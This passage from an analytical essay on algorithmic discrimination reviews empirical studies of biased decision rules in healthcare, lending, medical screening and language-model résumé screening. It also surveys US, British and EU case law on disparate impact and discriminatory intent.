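The three lenders and their losses are invented, but researchers have measured how real decision rules affect protected groups, usually without evidence of what the rules' designers intended. Their work estimates parts of H, the harm in the cost formula, and shows that an obvious measure of disparity can indicate the wrong direction.

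### A health score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places in these programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these products. The data included the scores, inputs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients whom a large academic hospital treated between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile.

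At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer list, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the list from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this partly to poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, and partly to how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients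 trust doctors. Spending was used as a proxy for need, but among equally ill people it was also correlated with race.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, give a formula that shows where such an error sits:

gap in predictions = gap in the true outcome + gap in measurement error + gap in estimation error

Black patients at the hospital had much greater medical need, averaging 1.9 active conditions to white patients' 1.2. The algorithm's measurement error understated their relative need and hid most of this gap, so their average score was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' was at the 50th. Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample and almost 18 percent of the automatic list. A regulator comparing selection rates would therefore have concluded that the software favoured them, because the disparity appears only in a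 comparison of equally ill people.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models of their own to predict different outcomes, then looked at the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
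| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

On these figures, the commonly claimed trade-off between fairness and accuracy exists for an insurer that wants to find expensive patients. A hospital that wants to find sick patients improves both by changing what its algorithm predicts.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* later revisited the case to examine which inputs such a model should have. It argues generally that when the target is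 faulty, adding a variable can make a model better at predicting the target but worse at predicting what people care about. The advice that a well-meaning planner should use every available variable therefore does not always hold.

None of this establishes why the manufacturer chose spending as the algorithm's target. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that spending may have been convenient, since health has no single obvious measure, or that it may have been exactly what hospitals and insurers wanted to predict, because it affects their profits. The scores would be identical either way. The manufacturer's willingness to try a new target slightly favours the first explanation, though it came only after outsiders had found the problem.

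The figures also measure places on a list, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not estimate how much illness the missing places caused. Doctors had a say in who enrolled but corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* points out that even an equal allocation of places can lead to unequal uptake, because enrolling depends on language, trust and knowing how the system works.

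### Mortgages

Lending studies come closer to H because they can report losses in dollars. The best-known study relies on how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, price default risk in the American mortgage market. They buy mortgages from lenders, take on the risk of default, and charge a fee set by a table of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the value of the house. Two borrowers in the same cell of the table are equally risky to the lender, so default risk can't explain a difference in their interest rates.

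*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett et al., 2022) found that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers paid more than comparable borrowers, by an estimated total of over $450 million a year across loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and a separate class of government-insured loans. Online lenders, which rely on algorithms, had gaps similar to other lenders' on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and smaller gaps on some of the insured loans. An earlier draft estimated $765 million and found that online lenders discriminated 40 percent less, so the comparison between software and people is sensitive to the data and method. Lenders might produce these gaps without hostility, by charging more wherever customers are less likely to shop around.

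*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) found that when lenders replace a traditional statistical model of mortgage default with machine learning, Black and Hispanic borrowers are less likely than others to gain. A more flexible model can produce this disparity by reconstructing race from other variables, which is proxy discrimination, or by finding more complicated links between permitted variables and default. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change in disparity to the second cause. If that holds generally, a perfect ban on proxies would leave much of the new disparity in place.

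Past prejudice can produce a model that favours its victims. Suppose a bank's hostile loan officers approved divorced applicants only if they seemed 95 percent likely to repay, but approved everyone else at 85 percent. The divorced people they approved would be unusually good risks. A model trained on repayment would learn that divorced borrowers are safe, and would treat new divorced applicants better than their risk justified. Rambachan and colleagues describe this result for pretrial release, where the more judges discriminated against a group, the more the model favours it. This requires that the officers or judges could see things about people that the model cannot, and that the model learns from what people went on to do rather than from past decisions. An auditor therefore cannot infer from the presence or absence of a disparity whether anyone was once hostile.

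### Calculators that leave out race

Designers of rules that ignore race usually mean to protect people. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a rule can go wrong in screening for type 2 diabetes. Earlier medical research suggested that screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds about 1.5 percent. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used US health survey data on 18,000 adults from 2011 to 2018 to build one model that estimated risk from age and body mass index and another that also used race and ethnicity.

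The race-blind model underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model would estimate a 1.15 percent risk of diabetes and not recommend a test, although about 2 percent of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, it would estimate a 1.9 percent risk and recommend a test, although the true figure is 1.3 percent. Overall, the model failed to recommend screening for nearly 14 percent of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and recommended it for about 9 percent of white patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

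This is the clearest case in which removing the protected trait hurt people in the groups it was supposed to help, but the size of the harm is less clear. The benefits and drawbacks of a test roughly balance at the 1.5 percent threshold, so a patient at 2 percent loses only a little, on average, by missing one. The percentages measure mistaken recommendations, most of which concern people near the threshold.

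Two other popular definitions of fairness also lead to mistakes here. With accurate estimates, 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of white patients are above the threshold. To screen the same 85 percent of each group, a clinic would have to raise the threshold to about 2.5 percent for Asian patients and lower it to about 1 percent for white patients, so some people in both groups would get the wrong advice. Equalising the share of diabetics missed in each group would require almost the same two thresholds.

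Including race in an algorithm can also disadvantage a group. A standard formula for kidney function adjusted for race in a way that implied Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* notes that this adjustment could limit Black patients' access to transplants. In 2020 Congress asked a federal health agency to review such algorithms. Whether including race helps a group depends on whether the adjustment is accurate and whether members of the group gain or lose from a higher score.

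When resources are limited, helping one group more can mean achieving less in total. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that spends $10,000 on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and risk arrest. Black residents lived farther from court, so their rides cost more. The plan that gave them about 30 percent of the rides produced the most extra appearances, 730. Giving them half reduced the total to 710. A lawmaker can then ask whether the more even split is worth 20 more missed hearings, which is a more precise question than whether the plan is fair.

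### Direct and systemic discrimination

Most experiments on discrimination change one fact, such as the name on a résumé, and see whether the decision changes. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, argue that this finds only part of the problem. They compare people who are equally qualified and split the difference in how a decision maker treats them:

total discrimination = direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

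Direct discrimination is the effect of group membership when everything else the decision maker sees stays the same. Systemic discrimination is the effect of differences in what the decision maker sees, such as a criminal record or a previous job, among equally qualified people. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) adds that systemic discrimination can come from discrimination earlier in a person's life or in another area of it.

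Bohren and colleagues give the example of an employer with a race-neutral rule about criminal records in a city where the police discriminate. Suppose the employer hires 60 percent of applicants without a record and 20 percent of those with one. Among equally qualified applicants, 10 percent of white people and 30 percent of Black people have a record, because the police stop Black people more often for the same conduct.

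white applicants hired: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

Black applicants hired: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

An experiment that sent out identical résumés under different names would find no discrimination, but equally qualified Black applicants are 8 percentage points less likely to get the job. If a second employer used the same rule and also cut Black applicants' chance of being hired by 5 points whatever their record, it would hire 43 percent of them. Total discrimination would then be 13 points, 5 of them direct and 8 systemic.

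Researchers can estimate direct and systemic discrimination without knowing anyone's intent. *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates that discrimination costs Black workers in the United States $3,740 a year in earnings. Of this, $2,230 is direct and $1,510 is systemic, coming through background characteristics such as education and past employment. Bohren and colleagues devised an experiment, the iterated audit, to measure systemic discrimination by following how discrimination in one decision affects the next. In one of their two field experiments, racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring.

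The split is a poor guide to motive. None of the three lenders uses marital status as an input, so direct discrimination is zero even at the hostile bank. Among applicants who would have repaid, each bank refuses 40 percent of the divorced and 2.5 percent of the others, and the formula assigns the whole 37.5-point gap to the systemic part, even though divorced people may change their names for reasons unrelated to any earlier injustice. Someone who shares Hellman's concern with compounding injustice would still have to ask why the records differ.

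Estimating total discrimination also requires a measure of how qualified people really are. The hospital study had medical records for this, but a bank sees repayment only from the people it approved, so it cannot easily tell how many of those it refused would have repaid.

### Whether a better model exists

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that when an algorithm has a disparate impact, there is almost always another that performs as well and has less of one. This is because many different models predict equally well but make their mistakes about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. If they are right, a bank can nearly always reduce a disparity without making its predictions worse.

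Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out how far a rule's disparity can in principle be reduced without lowering its predictive performance. A lending rule's score here is the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of defaulters it approves, so a perfect rule scores 1. In the original example, 80 percent of the 200 divorced applicants and 95 percent of the 800 others would repay, so a perfect rule would approve the two groups at those rates. Turning away 120 good borrowers from the larger group closes the gap with the smallest loss in score, 120/920, which leaves 0.87. Any rule that scores less than 0.87 has an alternative with equal approval rates and at least as good a score. The bank's rule approves 91 percent of good borrowers and 79 percent of defaulters, for a score of 0.12, so such an alternative exists.

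The bank therefore cannot claim that the disparity is mathematically unavoidable. But the proof constructs the alternative using knowledge of who will repay, which no bank has in advance. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is computationally intractable in general, even for a firm with full information, although such a firm could efficiently get very close.

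They then tested how much an ordinary search achieves. They trained 10,000 models on resampled data or with different random settings, drew 100, kept the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one part of the data, and tested it on another part not used in the search. On US census data, used to predict who earns over $50,000, the gap shrank by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Random forests also predicted slightly better, while logistic regression predicted worse. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the initial gap was tiny, nothing improved significantly.

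Testing on new data matters because a search can find a model that looks fair only by luck. Laufer and colleagues point out that someone can always construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one set of past applicants and no disparity on another, but that the rule would be useless for the next applicant. On the census data, the model that looked least discriminatory during the search was also the least discriminatory on new data between 30 and 73 percent of the time, so even an honest, careful firm will often have rejected a model that later proves less discriminatory.

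In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) ask when a firm may reasonably stop searching for a less discriminatory model. They trained about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Models of the same type often differed by about 20 percent in their gaps in selection rates between groups, but by less than 5 percent in accuracy. After about 60 models, each new one improved the results by only hundredths of a percent.

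Hays and colleagues' stopping rule is a version of the cost formula. A firm should train another model as long as the expected reduction in disparity is worth more than the training costs. If a one-point reduction is worth $100,000 to applicants and training a model costs $50, a gain of a hundredth of a point is worth $1,000, and the firm should continue well past 60 models. Training all four million of their models cost about $165 in computing time. They warn that real lenders have far more data, which makes each model more expensive to train and probably makes the models more alike, so a search would find smaller reductions in disparity.

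Applicants who sue usually have neither the data nor the computing power for such a search. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the best achievable combination of accuracy and equality for a large model by extrapolating from as few as seven small ones. The method could show that a better model exists without anyone having to build it, but the paper tests it only on synthetic data.

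### What lenders do with the choice

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how American lenders test their models. Most described removing one variable at a time and retraining. Only a few searched thousands of candidate models for the fairest one that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Many firms would accept almost no loss of performance, and some modellers rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure because the original scored 0.50. One interviewee found this hard to reconcile with firms letting a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it for other reasons.

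The interviews also suggest that unaware lenders are common, partly by design. Many firms keep data on race and sex away from the people who build models, for fear of disparate treatment, and some also withhold the results of tests for disparities. An engineer could be told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Firms mostly test for disparities by race and sex because regulators seem satisfied with that, so a bank that refused divorced applicants might never find out.

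One lender compared predicted default rates with each group's past default rates and treated the model as low risk if they matched. The health score would have passed a similar test, since its predicted costs matched each group's actual costs. Black, Bogen and colleagues don't report how large the disparities were at any firm, so their evidence is about how much effort lenders put into finding better models. That effort is still relevant to the claim that better models are available, because a model that could be built helps nobody if lenders stop looking after a few tries.

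### Language models that read résumés

Employers have begun to use language models to sort applicants, and researchers have tested these models with résumés that differ only in the name. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, had three models match over 500 résumés to over 500 job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of the tests and names associated with women in only 11 percent.

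Later audits found other patterns. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The models scored women higher than similar men and Black men lower than similar white men, differences that would change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave models realistic details such as the company's name and a limit on how many people it would interview. The models then preferred Black candidates to white ones and women to men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percent.

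Opposite results from similar software are hard to explain by a single motive. The direction of the disparity seems to depend on the model and the wording of the task, and newer models have since replaced the ones in these audits. Karvonen and Marks also found that models could infer race from clues such as the college a candidate attended, and that the models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. An employer that deletes names from résumés may therefore still get the disparity and see no sign of it in that reasoning.

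Because the résumés are otherwise identical, these audits measure direct discrimination and leave out the effects of earlier discrimination on real applicants' careers. They also measure single decisions, while the harm depends on how many employers make the same one. Suppose a qualified applicant tries five employers, each with its own screening method that wrongly rejects one qualified person in ten. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance of five rejections is one in 100,000. If all five employers use the same model, and it always gives the same résumé the same result, the chance is one in ten. An audit of any one employer's screening would find the same error rate in both cases.

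## What courts and legislatures require

An applicant who proves such a disparity still needs a law that treats it as a wrong. Some American laws do, while others require proof of the decision maker's intent, so the same refusal can be lawful under one law and open to challenge under another.

### Duke Power and the effects test

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company openly kept Black workers at a North Carolina power station in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on discrimination at work, took effect in July 1965. On the same day the company began to require two general aptitude tests, on top of a high-school diploma, for new jobs outside the labour department. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent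 of its Black men. Nobody had checked whether the tests or the diploma predicted good work, and employees who had neither went on doing their jobs satisfactorily.

The timing suggests a discriminatory motive, but the lower courts did not find one, and the company was paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted that finding and still ruled unanimously for the Black workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could keep a requirement that excluded Black workers only if it was related to the job. Burger also noted that the workers had attended inferior segregated schools, so the case fits what Hellman later called compounding injustice.

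Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII in 1991, with the same three steps used in lending. The applicant must prove that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

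Who bears the burden of proof at the middle step could decide a case about software. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required employers only to produce evidence of a justification, which the workers then had to disprove. The 1991 Act made employers prove the justification. If a model with several hundred variables rejects more women than men, and nobody knows whether its scores predict job performance, the women would probably lose under the 1989 rule because they could not disprove the justification, but the employer would lose under the 1991 Act because it could not prove it.

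The remedy under Title VII still depends on intent. Victims of intentional discrimination can receive compensatory and punitive damages, up to $300,000 per person at the largest employers, while victims of disparate impact can get only court orders and lost pay. This partly matches the approach of the economists who want every firm to pay for the harm it causes, with a further penalty for deliberate harm.

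The Supreme Court extended the effects test to housing in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). Texas distributes federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A Dallas charity that helps Black tenants find homes in white suburbs showed that the state had approved credits for 49.7 percent of the proposed units in areas with the fewest white residents but only 37.4 percent in areas with the most. Over 92 percent of the city's tax-credit units were in census tracts where white residents were a minority. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 allows claims based on effect alone. It relied on the Act's wording and purpose, and on Congress having amended the Act in 1988 after every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted such claims. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that these claims can expose prejudice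 that people disguise or don't know they have.

Kennedy also limited the ruling. A plaintiff must show that a specific policy caused the disparity, and a court may not push defendants towards racial quotas. The charity had won the legal argument but lost the case the next year because it could not identify such a policy.

Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that an effects test can threaten policies that help the people the test is meant to protect. Landlords in St Paul, Minnesota, had sued the city for enforcing its housing code against them, arguing that repairs would raise costs and leave fewer homes for Black tenants. A welfare economist would find it reasonable to ask whether enforcement had that effect, whatever the landlords' motives. If the repairs did leave tenants worse off, the city should look for another way to get rid of rats in their homes.

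### Purpose under the Constitution

The constitutional rule comes from *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold an official act unconstitutional "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact". The case, which Open Casebook's *Module 7* reprints in edited form, concerned a written test of verbal ability for police recruits in Washington, D.C. Applicants had to score at least 40 out of 80, and Black applicants failed at about four times the rate of white ones. Nobody claimed that the police department meant to exclude Black applicants. Justice Byron White reasoned that a white applicant who failed the test could not have complained of unequal treatment, so a Black applicant who failed could not either. That reasoning assumes that equal protection belongs to individuals, because it does not compare groups.

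White added that a disparity can be evidence of purpose, and the Court soon explained what other evidence counts. A non-profit developer wanted to build 190 subsidised homes in Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb where 27 of some 64,000 residents were Black. The village trustees refused to rezone the land, which they had long reserved for single-family houses. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Court told judges to start with the disparity, then look at the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, any departure from the usual procedures or criteria, and what officials had said. The developer could not prove a discriminatory purpose. If it had shown that race was one motivating factor, the village could still have won by proving that it would have refused anyway.

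The Supreme Court then sent the case back for a decision under the Fair Housing Act, and the appeals court held that the refusal could violate the Act through its effects, without proof of intent. The parties settled, and the village agreed to allow subsidised housing on another site. The trustees' motives and the number of homes blocked were the same in both decisions.

*Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) is the source of the distinction between acting "because of" an effect and acting "in spite of" it. Massachusetts ranked every qualified military veteran above all nonveterans for many state jobs, and over 98 percent of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney earned one of the highest marks in a 1973 examination, but the state ranked her behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had scored lower. The Court accepted that the legislators knew the preference would disadvantage women.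 It noted that the law also disadvantaged many men who had never served and helped the few women who had.

In a footnote, the Court accepted that an inevitable effect can support a strong inference that officials wanted it, but called such an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. He noted that the state could have given veterans extra points or a temporary preference, and thought its choice of the most extreme method was evidence of purpose. Marshall was using the existence of a less discriminatory alternative as evidence of intent, much as Landes and Posner would infer intent from a harm that was very easy to avoid. Under his approach, the knowing lender would have trouble defending the name-change variable once someone had offered it an equally accurate, less discriminatory model.

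### The number of laws at risk

White's main reason for requiring intent in *Davis* was that an effects test would endanger many laws. He mentioned tax, welfare, public service, regulatory and licensing laws, all of which can burden poor people more than rich ones and therefore the average Black person more than the average white person. In a footnote, he listed scholars' examples, including sales taxes, bail schedules, utility rates and bridge tolls.

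A toll of $4 a day costs someone who drives to work 250 days a year $1,000, which is 3.3 percent of a $30,000 income and 1.1 percent of a $90,000 income. If Black commuters are poorer on average, the toll falls more heavily on them, and under a strict effects test the city would need a compelling reason for it. Judges applying that test would have to search for a better version of nearly every public charge, which would make K in the cost formula enormous.

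The argument is strong against the test White described, under which a law with unequal effects fails without a compelling justification. It is weaker against the Title VII test, which requires an adequate justification. Employers have lived with that test since 1971 and still set hiring requirements. The difficulty of searching for alternatives also depends on the kind of rule. A court cannot easily try out alternative tax codes, but a bank can train alternative lending models and compare their results, so the reason for sparing legislatures applies poorly to lenders.

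Critics have also asked why courts should be less willing to correct a disparity because it is widespread. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases, which estimated that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court assumed the study was valid but upheld the sentence, because nothing showed that anyone in his case had acted with discriminatory purpose, and because accepting his claim would have cast doubt on the whole system of criminal punishment. Justice William Brennan's dissent called the second reason "a fear of too much justice".

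*Equal Protection and Disparate Impact* (Primus, 2003) describes two other objections to an intent requirement: Charles Lawrence's, that it misses unconscious racism, and David Strauss's, that it gives no meaningful results if judges apply it rigorously. Strauss's point applies to the lenders. To decide whether a bank acted because of divorce, a court has to imagine how the bank would have behaved if the variable had disadvantaged other people, but the name-change variable would then be useless to any bank.

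### Reasons that disqualify a government

In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court gave two reasons for ignoring motive altogether. Jackson, Mississippi, had run four swimming pools for white residents and one for Black residents. After a court declared that such segregation denied equal protection, the city stopped running all five pools, and the Supreme Court allowed it to do so. Justice Hugo Black wrote that courts can hardly identify the dominant motive of a group of legislators, and that striking down a law for its motive would be futile because the legislature could pass it again for better reasons.

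Fourteen years later the Court did strike down a law for its motive. Alabama's 1901 constitution took the vote from anyone convicted of a crime "involving moral turpitude", and its drafters said openly that they wanted to establish white supremacy. In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), Justice William Rehnquist wrote for a unanimous Court that the original purpose made the provision unconstitutional, even though Victor Underwood, one of the people it had barred from voting, was white.

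Garrett (2018), in *Unconstitutionally Illegitimate Discrimination*, uses *Hunter* to argue that bad intent matters because it makes a government's action illegitimate. Garrett doesn't deny that disparaging a group harms its members, but he thinks the lost votes and the insult don't fully account for the wrong in Alabama, where a government used its power for a purpose that no government may have. The argument resembles Hellman's claim that governments breach a duty when they act from a wish to harm. It also explains why Underwood could win even though the provision was struck down because it was meant to disenfranchise Black voters.

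Garrett answers Black's point about futility by arguing that judges have reason to distrust a government that has acted from a forbidden purpose, so it should not escape by quickly passing the same policy with a cleaner explanation. He concedes that this encourages officials to hide their motives, but thinks even insincere neutral language is worth having because it keeps open disparagement out of public life. Alabama's experience gives reason to question his optimism, since the state adopted a new moral-turpitude rule limited to felonies about a decade after *Hunter*, and challenges to that rule had failed by the time Garrett wrote.

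An economist could try to count lost legitimacy as a cost, for instance because people who distrust a government pay less tax. Garrett sometimes calls it a cost himself. But if it is only a cost, a large enough benefit could outweigh it, and a legislature whose racism nobody discovered would lose no legitimacy. His claim is stronger if a racist purpose disqualifies the act whatever its effects. The claim then has little bearing on the three lenders, since no one has to obey a private bank.

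### Taking race into account to avoid a disparity

An employer that changes a practice because of its racial effects has acted with race in mind. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters. Under the results, no Black candidate could have been promoted to the vacancies then open. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw the results out, and a group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had done well sued for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters, holding that an employer may discard results for racial reasons only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

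Justice Antonin Scalia warned in a separate opinion that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional. Primus had examined that question six years earlier. The *Davis* opinion stated that legislatures could adopt effects tests, but that remark was not needed to decide the case, and lawyers had repeated it for decades without examining it. Since *Davis*, the Court had become hostile to government efforts to redistribute opportunities among racial groups, even to remedy past discrimination. A statute that sorts workers by race and compares their results could look like such an effort.

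Primus thought in 2003 that the Court was unlikely to strike down disparate impact laws. If their purpose is to uncover hidden intent, they raise few constitutional problems, because nobody doubts that a legislature can prohibit intentional discrimination. If their purpose is to dismantle inherited racial hierarchy, they are more vulnerable. Primus warned against retreating to the first account, because doing so would remove the law's remaining concern with history. *Griggs* could support either account, since the timing of Duke Power's requirements was suspicious and its workers came from segregated schools.

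For algorithms, the most useful passage in *Ricci* may be the Court's statement that employers can consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A lender that compares candidate models before using any of them is in that position. A lender that reverses some decisions afterward to improve the totals by race is closer to New Haven's position. Adjusting the scores is riskier still, because the 1991 Act forbids employers to use different cut-offs for different races.

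### Admissions after 2023

When the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions* (SFFA), Chief Justice John Roberts warned universities against restoring the old system through application essays or other means. "What cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly," he wrote, quoting a case from the 1860s. Roberts did not say whether officials use race indirectly when they choose a neutral rule partly to increase diversity.

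A month earlier, a federal appeals court had considered such a rule. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exams in 2020 and reserved places equal to 1.5 percent of the eighth grade at each local middle school. Asian American students' share of the offers fell from 73 to 54 percent. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the court upheld the policy by two votes to one. It found that the school board had not acted in order to harm Asian American applicants. It also found no disparate impact on them, because they made up about 49 percent of applicants and received 54 percent of offers.

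The dissenting judge compared the new results with the old ones, which showed a large loss. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that the lower court's reasoning would allow deliberate discrimination against any group that still did better than average. Suppose a hostile bank cuts its approvals of divorced applicants from 80 to 60 percent, while approving 55 percent of everyone else. Under the appeals court's comparison, the cut has no disparate impact, so the court would not consider the bank's motive. The Supreme Court also declined to review Boston's use of ZIP codes to fill places at its selective schools, so *SFFA* has not settled whether a benign purpose makes a neutral proxy unlawful.

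### Skrmetti and near-perfect proxies

In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a Tennessee law that forbids doctors to give minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria but allows the same drugs for other conditions. The Court held that the law classifies patients by age and medical use, not by sex, so the state needed only a rational reason for it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that a doctor cannot apply the law without knowing the patient's sex, since a teenage boy may receive testosterone to develop a typically male body and a teenage girl may not.

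The majority revived *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), which upheld California's exclusion of normal pregnancy from its disability insurance. The Court had reasoned that the exclusion divided people into pregnant women and everyone else, a group that included women. On that reasoning, classifying people by a trait found only in one group does not classify them by group unless officials use the trait as a pretext. A state-owned bank could defend its name-change variable the same way, because some people who have kept their names are divorced. Fagan would impose strict liability for near-perfect substitutes, but under *Geduldig* an applicant would have to prove intent even if everyone with the trait belonged to the group.

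*Skrmetti* is also hard to reconcile with the affirmative action cases, in which the Court treated a reference to race as suspect however generous the reason for it. In *Skrmetti* the reason seems to have mattered, because the majority treated the Tennessee law's references to sex as incidental to a medical aim. If lower courts extend that approach, a government will be able to defend a rule that mentions a protected trait by explaining why it does so. The ruling did not change Title VII, and Congress had already reversed the result of *Geduldig* for employers in 1978.

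### Good motives in Britain and the European Union

Mr and Mrs James were both 61 when they went swimming at a council pool in Eastleigh, in southern England. Admission was free for people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so she got in free and he paid 75 pence. The council wanted to help people living on pensions and did not intend to favour women.

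In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three to two that the council's use of pension age to set swimming pool prices was direct sex discrimination. Its test was whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. Pension age was a facially neutral criterion, but it was higher for men than for women, so men had to be older to swim free. The council's good intentions were no defence. An American court hearing a constitutional claim would have asked whether the council charged Mr James because he was a man, or merely in spite of it.

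In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Bulgarian electricity company that put its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground in most places but at six or seven metres in a mostly Roma district, to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. The judges held that she could bring the claim because she was treated the same way as her neighbours, and that the practice would be direct discrimination if ethnic origin had determined the company's decision. They left that question to the Bulgarian authorities but noted that the company had said Roma were mainly responsible for tampering. Once the facts suggested discrimination, the company had the burden of proof. In an American disparate treatment case, the employer need only state a lawful reason, and the worker must then prove that it is false.

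If the practice were only indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart of disparate impact, the company would have to show that nothing less harmful would work. Even then it could lose, if the offence and inconvenience to residents were out of proportion to the tampering the practice prevented. An American defendant who proves necessity wins unless the other side produces a less harmful alternative. The European approach can therefore require a bank to give up its last $10,000 of profit to save its customers $360,000. Kaplow and Shavell would also require this, but Fagan's framework would not.

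British law also doesn't require claimants to explain the disparity. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Black and minority ethnic civil servants had passed a promotion test at about 40 percent of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't need to establish the reason before the employer had to justify the test. Applicants rejected by an opaque model will often be unable to explain a disparity either.

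### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed ruling so far on how the intent and effect standards apply to screening software sold to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday argued that a software vendor is not an employer under the discrimination statutes.

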